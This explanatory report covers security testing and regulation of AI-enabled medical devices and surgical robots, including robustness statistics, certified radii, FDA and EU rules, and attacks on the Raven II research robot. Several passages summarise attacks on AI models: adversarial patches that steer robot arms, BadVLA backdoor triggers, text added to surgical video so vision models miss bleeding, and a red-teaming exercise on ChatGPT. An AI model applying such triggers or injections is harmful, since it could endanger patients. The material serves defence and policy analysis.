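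Suppose the specification of an X-ray reading aid requires it to find 95% of tumours in images from five makes of X-ray machine. The manufacturer verifies this on stored images, then validates the aid by having radiologists use it in realistic conditions. The aid can pass both tests even if an attacker could make it miss every tumour, because no requirement covers attacks.

The manufacturer could add such a requirement, for example that an attacker who changes no pixel by more than four brightness steps must fail on at least 70% of scans. Verification would then have to address an attack. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* similarly states that a threat model specific to the device helps manufacturers choose suitable test methods. The FDA recommends including cybersecurity tests in verification and validation, and cautions that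 the standard software activities are not enough. But a requirement about attackers is much harder to test than one about ordinary scans.

### What 3,000 correct results prove

Suppose the aid reads 3,000 randomly chosen scans without an error. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would have a 99.9% chance of reading each scan correctly, and the chance of 3,000 correct results in a row would be:

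0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher error rate would make a perfect run even less likely, so the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For *n* scans without an error, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

This is good evidence about ordinary use, as long as the 3,000 scans resemble those the aid will be used on, but it is no evidence about a scan that someone has chosen because the aid gets it wrong. If an attacker can raise or lower each pixel of a single 224 × 224 image by one brightness step, or leave it alone, there are 3^50,176 possible versions, a number with almost 24,000 digits. Even if the manufacturer tested 3,000 random versions without an error, an attacker who follows the model's gradient might still need only a few steps to find a version that the aid gets wrong.

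The manufacturer's test measures the average case, while security depends on the worst case:

Average case: the probability that f(x) ≠ y

Worst case: the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f is the model, x a random scan, y the correct answer and δ the attacker's change. The worst-case error rate can be far higher than the average-case rate, but it can't be lower, because the attacker can always choose to change nothing.

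Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small models on seven sets of medical images, both with ordinary image defects and under attack. Their preferred model kept 92% of its normal performance on images with blur, noise, compression and similar defects, but 18% against projected gradient descent. They consider the ordinary defects more relevant because a small model in a clinic is more likely to meet a poor image than an attacker with full access to the model. That is a fair way to set priorities for accidents, but a manufacturer shouldn't offer the 92% as evidence that a device resists attacks.

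The models that are easiest to attack can even score better on accuracy tests. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) took images that a model had classified correctly, altered each one very slightly so that the model chose a different class, and relabelled it with that wrong class. To a specialist, the altered images would have looked like ordinary images with the wrong labels. A second model trained only on these images still classified 59% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

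The second model must have learned from faint patterns that the alterations introduced and people can't see. Such patterns do help to tell tissues apart, so models learn them in training and score better on accuracy tests. But an attacker can replace one class's patterns with another's without visibly changing the image.

### Security testing of the device

The FDA recommends four main kinds of cybersecurity testing in its 2026 guidance. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

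| Test | What the manufacturer submits | Example for the reading aid |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Evidence that it implemented each requirement | Nobody can open a scan without an account |
| Threat mitigation | Evidence that its measures work against the threats in its threat model | The aid rejects a scan with an invalid digital signature |
| Vulnerability testing | Results of tests with malformed inputs, searches for known flaws, code analysis and attempts to combine several flaws | A damaged image file doesn't crash the aid |
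| Penetration testing | A report on a staged break-in, including its scope, duration and methods | Testers on the hospital network try to replace a stored scan |

Testing whether a device meets its security requirements is ordinary verification. Penetration testers also look for weaknesses that the specification missed. A successful break-in shows the manufacturer that the device has a problem. If two testers find nothing in two weeks, the manufacturer learns only what two people with their skills can do in that time. No formula like 3/*n* turns that result into a limit on what someone else could do in a year with a copy of the device.

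The scope of the test matters just as much. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the researchers' earlier work, in which they examined 15 AI-enabled devices and judged 11 susceptible to false data. That data could enter through endoscope cameras, image archives and other equipment, often from another company. A penetration test that covered only the manufacturer's own software could miss all of these entry points.

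If a manufacturer postpones fixing a flaw found in testing, the FDA wants it to state in its submission when the fix will come and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive the fix.

Testers can do all of this without checking whether the model misreads an altered scan. The manufacturer has to test that separately.

### Searching for inputs that fool the model

In a search-based robustness test, the tester attacks the model on each of several hundred or several thousand scans and counts how often it still gives the right answer. This count can overstate the model's robustness, because a weak attack may miss errors that a stronger one would find.

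*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a well-known checklist for making such tests reliable. Testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds, and confirm that each attack has run long enough. AutoAttack, a popular package, runs four attacks with fixed settings and checks automatically that they have finished. The fixed settings make results comparable but prevent the package from adapting to a new defence.

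Mouton and colleagues used AutoAttack on models for five sets of medical images, with changes of at most four brightness steps per pixel. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training:

| Images | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue, with blur, noise and similar defects | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
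| Retina, with the same kinds of defects | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| All five sets, under attack | 0.04% at most | 57% to 74% |

A manufacturer that looked only at results for unaltered images would choose ordinary training both times. The results for images with defects suggest that adversarial training can also help against accidents, at least on these two sets. But the images were only 32 × 32 pixels, and the trade-off could differ on full-size scans.

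The 57% to 74% is also an upper limit. A better attack could lower the figure, so a search can prove that a model is weak but not that it is strong. Manufacturers also cannot easily calculate the exact answer. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) notes that this problem is coNP-hard, which in practice means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every network.

### What a certified radius guarantees

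A certificate approaches the problem from the other side, by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. For large image models, the best-known method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change it can withstand. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the scan and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
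2. Run the model on each copy and return the most common answer.
3. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer, and take a cautious lower limit.
4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.326. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, then:

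R = 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58

The size of an attacker's change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. If that size is below 0.58, the answer stays the same, whatever method the attacker used.

The proof uses the worst case among all models with the same p. An attacker's change of size d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the probability of the original answer drops most for a model with a flat boundary between its two answers, perpendicular to the shift. Even this model still gives the original answer with probability Φ(p′ − d/σ), where p′ = Φ⁻¹(p). For d = 0.3, that is about 87%. The probability falls to one half only when d reaches R.

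This method also uses random samples, but they support a claim about the worst case. The device adds the noise after the attacker has altered the scan, and the proof covers every alteration within the radius. If about 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, they show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99.

Unfortunately, 0.58 is small. It covers a change of 148 brightness steps to one pixel, about 15 steps to each of 100 pixels, or two-thirds of a step to every pixel in a 224 × 224 image. An attack that changes every pixel by one step has a size of 224/255, or about 0.88, so the certificate doesn't cover it, even though nobody could see the difference.

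More noise gives a larger radius, and Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise. But noise costs accuracy. These are their results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs:

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Share both correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

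The cost could be worse for a reading aid, since noise that leaves a dog recognisable might hide a small tumour.

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain what a certificate leaves out:

- The answer may be wrong. A model that calls every scan healthy never changes its answer, so every scan gets a certificate.
- Someone may already have altered the scan. The certificate then protects the wrong answer.
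- Rotating or shifting an image can change many pixels a lot, so a certificate of this kind is unlikely to cover it.
- The certificate doesn't address hidden triggers from poisoned training data, or theft of the model.

A patch on a camera lens is also far outside the radius. If it covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each by half the brightness range, the total change has size 25.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may currently amount to "security theater". This is a little harsh for certificates in a technical file, because the manufacturer tests the model on scans whose correct answers it knows and can report how many answers are both correct and certified. The criticism is stronger for a device in a clinic, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance and a doctor might take "certified" to mean that the diagnosis is right.

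Certification also takes a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 model runs per image, which took about 110 seconds on one graphics card, according to *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a hospital with 200 scans a day would need about six hours of computing daily. That is feasible for X-rays but far too slow for live surgical video. Park and colleagues train a second model to predict the radius in a single run. To calibrate it, they assume that new images come from the same population as the calibration images. An attacker's image may not come from that population, so the faster method partly brings back the average-case assumption that certificates were supposed to avoid.

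Reviewers should also check what "certified" means. Fillioux and colleagues certify a limit on how far a medical model's stated confidence can drift from its real accuracy under attack. This is useful because a radiologist may treat "95% likely" very differently from "60% likely". But the limit is a good estimate rather than a guarantee, because they use the confidence's gradient at the original image to estimate how fast it can change, and it may change faster nearby. In their tests on familiar kinds of images, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges they checked.

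### Red-teaming language models

A radius is of little use for a chatbot, because an attacker can rewrite the whole message instead of making small changes. Developers rely more on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical cases. Medically trained reviewers checked 1,504 answers from several versions of ChatGPT for safety, privacy, accuracy and bias, and judged 20.1% of them inappropriate. OpenAI replaced these models long ago, but the figure is still hard to interpret.

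The 20.1% comes from participants who were trying to cause problems, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary use. More skilled attackers might have succeeded far more often, so the figure can't be treated as a worst case. The individual failures are more useful than the percentage because they show the developer what to fix, and the developer can reuse the prompts to test the next version.

### What manufacturers disclose

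The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, and several research teams have searched these summaries for evidence of testing. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) read the summaries of all 168 AI-enabled devices from 2024 and found that 91 (54%) mentioned cybersecurity. Mitra and colleagues found that for over 65% of AI-enabled devices, the summary either gave no method for assessing security risks or described one they considered inadequate. They develop competing methods, so their standard may be strict. They also found that mentions of security have become more common, from none before 2014.

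*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of robustness in 299 of 519 summaries, or 58%. The share of all 1,105 summaries is only 27%, because the study had excluded 586 for lacking any relevant evidence. Most of the evidence concerned repeatability, such as whether a device gives the same result when it measures the same patient twice. The criteria for robustness included noise, missing data and different scanners, but not attacks, so a device could count as robust without anyone having tried to fool it.

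Evidence on ordinary safety is also limited. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found safety assessments for only 195 of 691 devices. Validation seldom extends to patients' health. A 2026 review is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

The public summaries are much shorter than the confidential files that FDA reviewers see. Manufacturers of nearly all the devices authorised in 2024 probably had to submit security information by law, so a summary that doesn't mention security is weak evidence that nobody tested the device's security. The studies therefore measure disclosure better than testing, and none of them counted how many manufacturers had searched for adversarial examples. Still, a hospital choosing between two reading aids usually has only the public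 documents.

### Who can check the tests

The FDA wants to know who carried out each security test and how independent the testers were of the developers. If an outside company did the work, the manufacturer should submit its original report. Independence probably matters even more for tests of the model, given the record of failed defences.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* points out that the manufacturer's risk analysis is particularly difficult for AI. EU notified bodies also have difficulty assessing that analysis. They are already short of cybersecurity experts, and presumably even fewer people also know how to attack a trained model.

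An assessor without this specialist skill can still ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked, whether the attack had stopped improving before they ended it, and what happened when they allowed larger changes to the input. With no limit on the size of the change, a working attack on an image classifier should succeed almost every time, so if it doesn't, the test is probably faulty. Certificates are easier to check, because an assessor with access to the model can repeat the sampling on a few scans.

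Some researchers would rather require models whose reasoning people can inspect. *Towards quality management* rejects this as a general rule for medical AI, partly because judgements of interpretability can be subjective. Heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced the model can help an assessor spot a fragile model, but they don't measure how hard a model is to fool.

### When the manufacturer retrains the model

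All of this evidence applies to one version of a model. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so every certified radius needs recalculating, and an attack that failed on the old version may work on the new one. In the ChatGPT exercise, 21.5% of GPT-3.5's appropriate answers became inappropriate in newer versions, even though the newer versions gave fewer inappropriate answers overall.

Repeated retraining also weakens the 3,000-scan test. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of making no errors on the test. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one makes no errors is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reporting only that version would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The manufacturer should choose a version, then test it once on new scans.

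The FDA recommends repeating cybersecurity tests at regular intervals after release, for example once a year. If a manufacturer retrains its model every three months, annual testing could leave three out of four versions untested. A predetermined change control plan could close this gap. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to link each update they foresee to protocols for testing and cybersecurity. For a reading aid, the plan could require the same search for adversarial examples before every release and set a minimum score that the new version must reach.

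Investigators also need to know which version a hospital was using when something went wrong. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends keeping records of the software version, its configuration and the model's lineage (the earlier model and data it came from). Without these records, a manufacturer could have a complete set of test reports and still not know which one applies to the affected scan.

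## How can surgical robots be attacked, and which rules reach them?

Surgical robots hold a camera and instruments inside a patient and move them on a surgeon's command. In experiments on a research robot, attackers altered the surgeon's commands, took over the arms and forced the robot to stop. EU and US device law already require manufacturers to guard against such attacks. But the FDA's first guidance specifically on surgical robots is still a draft. It excludes robots that act on their own and those controlled from outside the operating room.

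Surgical robots are widely used. Intuitive, the market leader, reported more than 3.1 million procedures with its da Vinci robots in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*.

### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument

In teleoperation, every movement passes through the same loop:

1. At the console, sensors measure the position of the surgeon's hands many times a second.
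2. A cable or network carries these measurements to the robot.
3. The robot's control software scales the movement down, so that 3 cm at the console might become 1 cm in the patient, and calculates the angle each joint should have.
4. The software sends commands to the motors, and sensors report how far the motors have turned.
5. A camera films the instruments, and the surgeon watches the image and adjusts the next movement.

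An attacker on the network can change the commands the robot receives. Malicious code in the control software can make the robot act wrongly even when the commands arrive intact. An attacker can also mislead the surgeon by changing the camera image, without tampering with the robot.

Surgeons correct small errors all the time by watching the screen, which gives some protection against slow interference. They can do much less about fast interference or a late image. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with an average delay of 155 milliseconds, as Marescaux and colleagues reported in *Transatlantic robot-assisted telesurgery*. Suppose an instrument moves at 20 mm a second and the surgeon takes a quarter of a second to react. Before the surgeon can stop it, the instrument travels:

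20 × (0.155 + 0.25) ≈ 8 mm

If an attacker held up the image by another half second, the distance would be about 18 mm, even though every command was genuine.

### Interference on the way to the robot

In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues attacked the Raven II, a two-armed robot that American universities developed for research. Its console and arms communicated over a network using a published protocol. The researchers interfered with the connection while operators moved rubber blocks around a pegboard, a standard exercise for trainee surgeons.

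| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dropped, delayed or reordered commands | The arms moved jerkily and became hard to control |
| Changed the commands | The arms moved by a different distance or angle from the one the operator intended |
| Sent commands of their own | The robot ignored or overrode the operator |
| Triggered the emergency stop repeatedly | Nobody could use the robot |

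Operators would notice most of these effects at once, but that alone would not restore a surgeon's control. The emergency stop was the easiest target. The Raven II halts when a command would move its arms dangerously, and a single message could trigger this stop. By repeating the attack, the researchers could prevent the robot from restarting properly.

Bonaci and colleagues concluded that encrypting and authenticating the commands would add little overhead and prevent many of the attacks. Authentication lets the robot check that each message came from the real console and that nobody has changed it. But someone who controls part of the network can still delay or discard messages they can't read, so the robot also has to handle commands that arrive late or not at all.

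### Commands corrupted inside the robot

Encryption doesn't help if the attacker's code is running on the robot's computer, because the computer has to decrypt the commands to use them. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied this case, also on the Raven II, in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*. Their code waited for a critical moment in the operation and then corrupted the commands to the motors. The robot's safety checks missed the change, and the arms jumped or the robot halted mid-procedure.

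A surgeon would be too slow to prevent a jump caused by a false command. Suppose the command applies a force of 5 newtons to an arm with an effective mass of 0.5 kg. The arm accelerates at 10 m/s², so after *t* seconds it has moved ½ × 10 × t² metres. It moves 2 mm in the first 20 milliseconds and, if nothing stopped it, would move 31 cm in the quarter of a second before the surgeon starts to react. After one millisecond, though, it has moved only 0.005 mm, so a computer has time to stop it.

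The researchers built a detector that predicts what each command would do. It uses the arm's equation of motion, which in simplified form is:

M(q) · a + h(q, v) = τ

Here q is the joints' positions, v their speeds and a their accelerations. M describes how the arm's mass is distributed, h covers effects such as gravity and friction, and τ is the turning force the motors would apply under the command. The detector gets q and v from the sensors and τ from the command. It solves for a, predicts the arm's next movement, and can block the command if that movement would be unsafe. In the experiments, it detected and stopped malicious commands with an average accuracy of 90%.

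This is a good result for a first attempt, but a robot in daily use would need far fewer false alarms. A robot that receives 1,000 commands a second gets 7.2 million in a two-hour operation. A detector that wrongly flagged just one in a million would still interrupt the surgeon about seven times.

The detector also can't tell who is in control. If an attacker takes over the link and moves the arms smoothly, every command looks physically reasonable. Authentication stops that attack but can't stop corrupted motor commands, so a robot needs both defences. Running the detector on a separate computer would help, because code that can change the motor commands might also be able to switch off a detector on the same machine.

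### Is a commercial robot harder to attack?

Commercial surgical robots can probably be attacked too, though there is little public evidence. The Raven II is a research robot that has never been approved for use on patients. Its software is available to other laboratories, which made it easy to study and attack. Commercial manufacturers keep their software secret, and in an ordinary operation the console is in the same room as the patient, so the surgeon's commands don't have to cross the internet. An attacker would need another way in, such as a maintenance connection, an infected update or physical access.

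Gordon, Ikoma and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting procedural care*, write that surgical robots have numerous points of vulnerability and that there have been "real-world demonstrations" of successful attacks. The Raven II experiments were real in that physical arms moved, but no patient was involved. They show what an attacker could do after gaining access to a robot, but provide much less evidence of how hard it is to gain access to a commercial product.

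The trade site Surgical Robotics Technology reviewed public disclosures of vulnerabilities in medical devices and found none that mentioned a surgical robot. The site suggests this is because outside researchers can't easily buy one, which seems more likely than the robots' software having no vulnerabilities. Researchers can buy a used insulin pump and take it apart at home, but a hospital that owns a surgical robot has little reason to lend it to them.

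Incident reports wouldn't necessarily reveal an attack either. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. Instruments had moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6% of them, or roughly 900 cases. There is no particular reason to suspect attacks in these cases. But if an attacker caused such a movement, the hospital would probably blame a malfunction unless the robot kept detailed records.

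### Robots that see and learn

A robot that uses fixed equations to copy the surgeon's hand movements has no trained model for an attacker to fool. Newer systems use trained models to interpret the camera image, and some also use them to choose movements.

Zhang and colleagues got general-purpose vision models to miss real bleeding by adding text to surgical video. The models only gave advice in that experiment, but if a robot acted on their answers, the same error could make it move wrongly.

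Most research on attacking learned control systems uses ordinary robot arms. These arms can run on a vision-language-action model, which produces the next movement from a camera image and a written instruction. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small coloured patch in the camera's view. The robot's success rate fell to zero on some simulated tasks. One version of the attack steered the arm along a path the attacker chose.

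Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) poisoned models of this kind in *BadVLA*. The robots worked almost normally until a hidden trigger appeared in the image, and then the attack succeeded nearly every time. The trigger still worked after further training. Surgical robots could inherit such a trigger if their makers build on pretrained models, as makers of medical image models do.

These results don't transfer directly to an operating room. An attacker would struggle to place a coloured patch inside a patient's abdomen, though one with access to the video link could add it to the image. A poisoned model might be the more practical threat, because its trigger could be something that appears in normal operations, such as a particular type of surgical clip, and the attacker wouldn't need to be near the patient.

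In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out a key stage of gallbladder removal, in which it clips and cuts a duct and an artery. In laboratory tests, it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders without human help. One model watches the video and writes short instructions, and a second model turns them into movements. The study did not test resistance to attack, but this design gives an attacker an additional target, because a false instruction from the first model could lead the second to perform the wrong step even when the second is working correctly.

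Robots in hospitals are much less autonomous. For example, Moon Surgical's Maestro system, which appears in FDA slides on device autonomy, holds the camera and instruments for a surgeon standing at the table. But in August 2026, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), the US health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

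Long-distance surgery is now closer to routine. In June 2025, Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, remotely removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, ABC News reported. A team beside the patient was ready to take over. The surgeon's commands in such an operation cross a long-distance network, as they did in the experiment by Bonaci and colleagues, so that experiment is more relevant now than when most surgeons sat a few metres from the patient.

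### What the FDA asks of surgical robots

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. Many reach the market through a comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate. For example, the FDA cleared Intuitive's da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments in March 2026, 89 days after it received the file, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry. Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026) shows that the predicate was an earlier version of the same instruments.

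These instruments measure the force they apply to tissue and let the surgeon feel it at the console. This should help surgeons be gentler, but it also adds a signal that an attacker could falsify. A surgeon who felt too little resistance might press too hard.

A new type of robot may need a De Novo request, which leads to specific rules for that type. The FDA granted one in February 2024 for Virtual Incision's miniature robot, MIRA. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024) lists the conditions, which include tests of how accurately the device moves, a hazard analysis, and verification and validation of its software. Testing must show that the robot "performs as intended under anticipated conditions of use". That wording leaves out attacks, but the hazard analysis should cover movements caused by an attacker as well as accidental ones.

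For decades, the FDA had no guidance specifically for surgical robots. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2015) asked how robots would work with other equipment and whether training could reduce their risks. In late September 2026, it released draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices (FDA, *CDRH New*, list of 24 September 2026). Medmarc, an insurer, believes this is the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre.

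*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft with criteria for latency (the delay between a command and its effect), system stability, instrument motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, wireless technology and cybersecurity. The draft also covers clinical data, labelling and training.

Several of these criteria matter for security even where they concern ordinary performance. A manufacturer that knows how much delay its robot can tolerate can design the robot to respond when an attacker exceeds that limit. Accurate position measurements help detect when an arm isn't following its commands. The manufacturer would still have to test separately how the robot behaves when someone varies the delay on purpose.

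The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. As Medmarc explains, it classes teleoperation as local if the console is in the same operating room as the patient, and remote if it is anywhere else. Remote and autonomous robots are outside its scope, although the FDA says some of its advice may be relevant to them. This exclusion is a problem for security because remote robots are the most exposed to attacks on the link between console and robot. Their manufacturers still have to meet the cybersecurity statute, and the FDA already advises them in its general guidance to treat networks as hostile. But neither the statute nor the general guidance specifies how much delay is safe in surgery or who should take over when the connection fails.

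#### The dispute over the draft

Industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices and align the draft with other guidance, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, a trade association, asked for a "more risk based and less prescriptive" document in a letter of 23 November, according to a Targeted News Service headline.

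The request for alignment is reasonable because a manufacturer of a surgical robot already has to prepare a threat model, security tests and architecture views under the general guidance. If the robot guidance repeated these requirements in different words, companies would spend time reconciling the two documents with no benefit to patients. A cross-reference would be enough for encryption or software updates.

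The guidance specific to robots should be kept. General guidance can't cover what a robot's arms should do when commands stop arriving, or how a manufacturer should show that a false motor command won't injure anyone. More prescriptive advice could be useful there, because a laboratory can test a limit on sudden movement. Very different robots would probably need different limits, so the FDA could require each manufacturer to set and justify its own.

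#### Plans for remote and autonomous robots

The FDA held a workshop on remote and autonomous robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the workshop was meant to improve the agency's understanding of users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc reports that the programme included terminology, technical considerations and future policy. RAPS reports that progress in several fields has accelerated autonomous capabilities.

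A workshop creates no duties for manufacturers. The FDA has also made guidance on surgical robots one of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even if it finalises the current draft that year, remote and autonomous robots could still have no guidance of their own unless the agency widens the draft's scope.

### What EU law requires of a robot

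Under the MDR, a surgical robot's risk class depends on what the robot does, because there is no separate class for surgical robots. A robot that delivers energy to the body in a potentially hazardous way, such as cutting tissue with an electric current, is in class IIb. Instruments intended specifically for direct contact with the heart or the central nervous system are in class III. Reusable surgical instruments are in class I, but that category excludes instruments connected to a powered device, so a robot's scissors don't qualify. Software that drives the robot has the same class as the robot. A notified body will therefore normally be involved.

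The MDR's duty to prevent unauthorised access applies to the console and the robot. It doesn't extend as easily to everything between them:

| Part of the system | EU rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Console, robot and control software | MDR | Cybersecurity statute and FDA guidance |
| Hospital network | NIS2 for the hospital, and the manufacturer's stated security requirements under the MDR | The manufacturer should design for a hostile network |
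| Public network to a distant console | NIS2 for the network operator | The manufacturer should design for a hostile network |
| Trained model that moves the arms | MDR, and the AI Act from August 2028 | Cybersecurity statute, FDA guidance and the draft guidance on AI |

A hospital that offers long-distance surgery therefore depends on a telecoms company that device law doesn't cover. This is tolerable if the manufacturer designs the robot so that a network failure can't injure the patient.

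Surgical robots also have their own technical standard, IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019. It covers "basic safety and essential performance" and belongs to the IEC 60601 series on medical electrical equipment. The series defines basic safety as freedom from unacceptable physical risks in normal use and under a single fault. This definition has the same weakness as the MDR's single-fault rule, because an attacker could corrupt both a motor command and the sensor reading that would expose it.

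The technical report IEC TR 60601-4-5 covers security in medical electrical equipment. It builds on industrial standards that rank protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand, from casual misuse up to skilled groups with extensive resources. A manufacturer and a notified body could use this ranking to agree on how much protection a robot needs, although the report isn't binding.

#### Machinery law

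If a surgical robot also counts as machinery, the MDR requires it to meet the safety requirements of EU machinery law wherever these are more specific than the MDR's own. The new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard.

The new machinery regulation covers deliberate attacks more explicitly than the MDR's safety requirements do. If a robot meets the definition of machinery, its manufacturer would have trouble arguing that attacks by strangers are outside its responsibility. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an X-ray reading aid, which is only software. It is uncertain how notified bodies will apply the new wording to surgical robots, since the MDR still refers to the older machinery directive that the regulation replaces.

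#### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act doesn't apply to a robot that only uses fixed equations to copy the surgeon's hand movements, because no part of it is an AI system. If someone repeated the Raven II attacks on commands and motors against a commercial robot of this kind, Article 15 of the Act would not cover them. The attacks would fall under the MDR and, where it applies, machinery law.

A trained model that moves the instruments would be high-risk, because its failure could endanger the patient. A model that only labels the video for later teaching would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, unless an attacker could use it to get into the rest of the robot.

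### Is an emergency stop safe during surgery?

Engineers often design a machine to enter a safe state when something goes wrong, meaning a condition in which it can't cause further harm. For a factory robot, this usually means stopping. In surgery, the best response depends on what the robot is doing at the time:

| What the robot is doing | Risk if it simply freezes | Better response |
|---|---|---|
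| Moving the camera between two steps | Little, if the stop is short | Stop |
| Holding a bleeding artery closed | The arm blocks the team's access | Keep the grip until someone at the table can take over |
| Passing a needle through tissue | Tissue may tear if the patient moves | Let the arm give way gently |
| Cutting with an electric current | Burns, if the current stays on | Switch off the current, then hold still |

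No single automatic response suits all four cases, because always releasing the robot's grip would be dangerous in the second and always locking its joints would be dangerous in the third.

Robotic procedures are also interrupted when there is no attacker. In the reports that Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed, the surgical team had interrupted 1,104 procedures (10.4% of the events) to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule. Teams cope with these interruptions, but coping takes time. If a patient is losing 200 ml of blood a minute and the team needs five minutes to remove the robot and reach the vessel by hand, the patient loses a litre, about a fifth of an adult's blood.

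An attacker can wait for a critical point in the operation, as the code in the Raven II experiment did. A safety function that stops the robot readily is also easier for an attacker to trigger, but making it less sensitive would slow the robot's response to a real malfunction. A manufacturer can avoid part of this trade-off by authenticating commands before they reach the safety function, so that a stranger's message can't trigger it. The stop button beside the patient should still work without any network.

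A detector could also respond without stopping the whole robot, by discarding one suspicious command, holding the arm in place and warning the surgeon. If more suspicious commands followed, the robot could slow down, switch off any cutting current and hand control to someone in the room. Staff would need to practise this, because a surgeon who sees a warning for the first time during heavy bleeding may do the wrong thing.

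EU machinery law requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process without creating additional risks and, where necessary, to trigger protective movements. It also exempts machines if an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. These rules support designing a surgical robot's emergency stop around the patient's condition as well as the movement of the arms.

Remote surgery makes the handover much harder. If the connection fails, the remote surgeon can neither see nor help, so a surgeon beside the patient has to be able to finish the operation or at least make the patient safe. The team in Angola was there for this reason. A local surgeon also makes a network attack less useful, provided that surgeon can take control of the robot without permission from the remote console. This safeguard limits the benefits of remote surgery, because the hospitals that most need a distant specialist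 may have nobody on site who can take over.

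## What follows when a weakness is found or a patient is harmed?

Authorities in the EU and the US can act against an insecure device without proving that its manufacturer intended harm. Under new EU rules, a patient injured by a defective device can claim full compensation from the manufacturer even if a hacker was also to blame. But someone must first notice that something went wrong, and an attack that causes a wrong diagnosis can go undetected because such errors rarely look deliberate.

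### The Contec patient monitor

The CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec, is a bedside monitor that shows vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Hospitals in the EU and the US use it, sometimes under another brand name. Its software has no trained model, but the same rules apply to AI-enabled devices.

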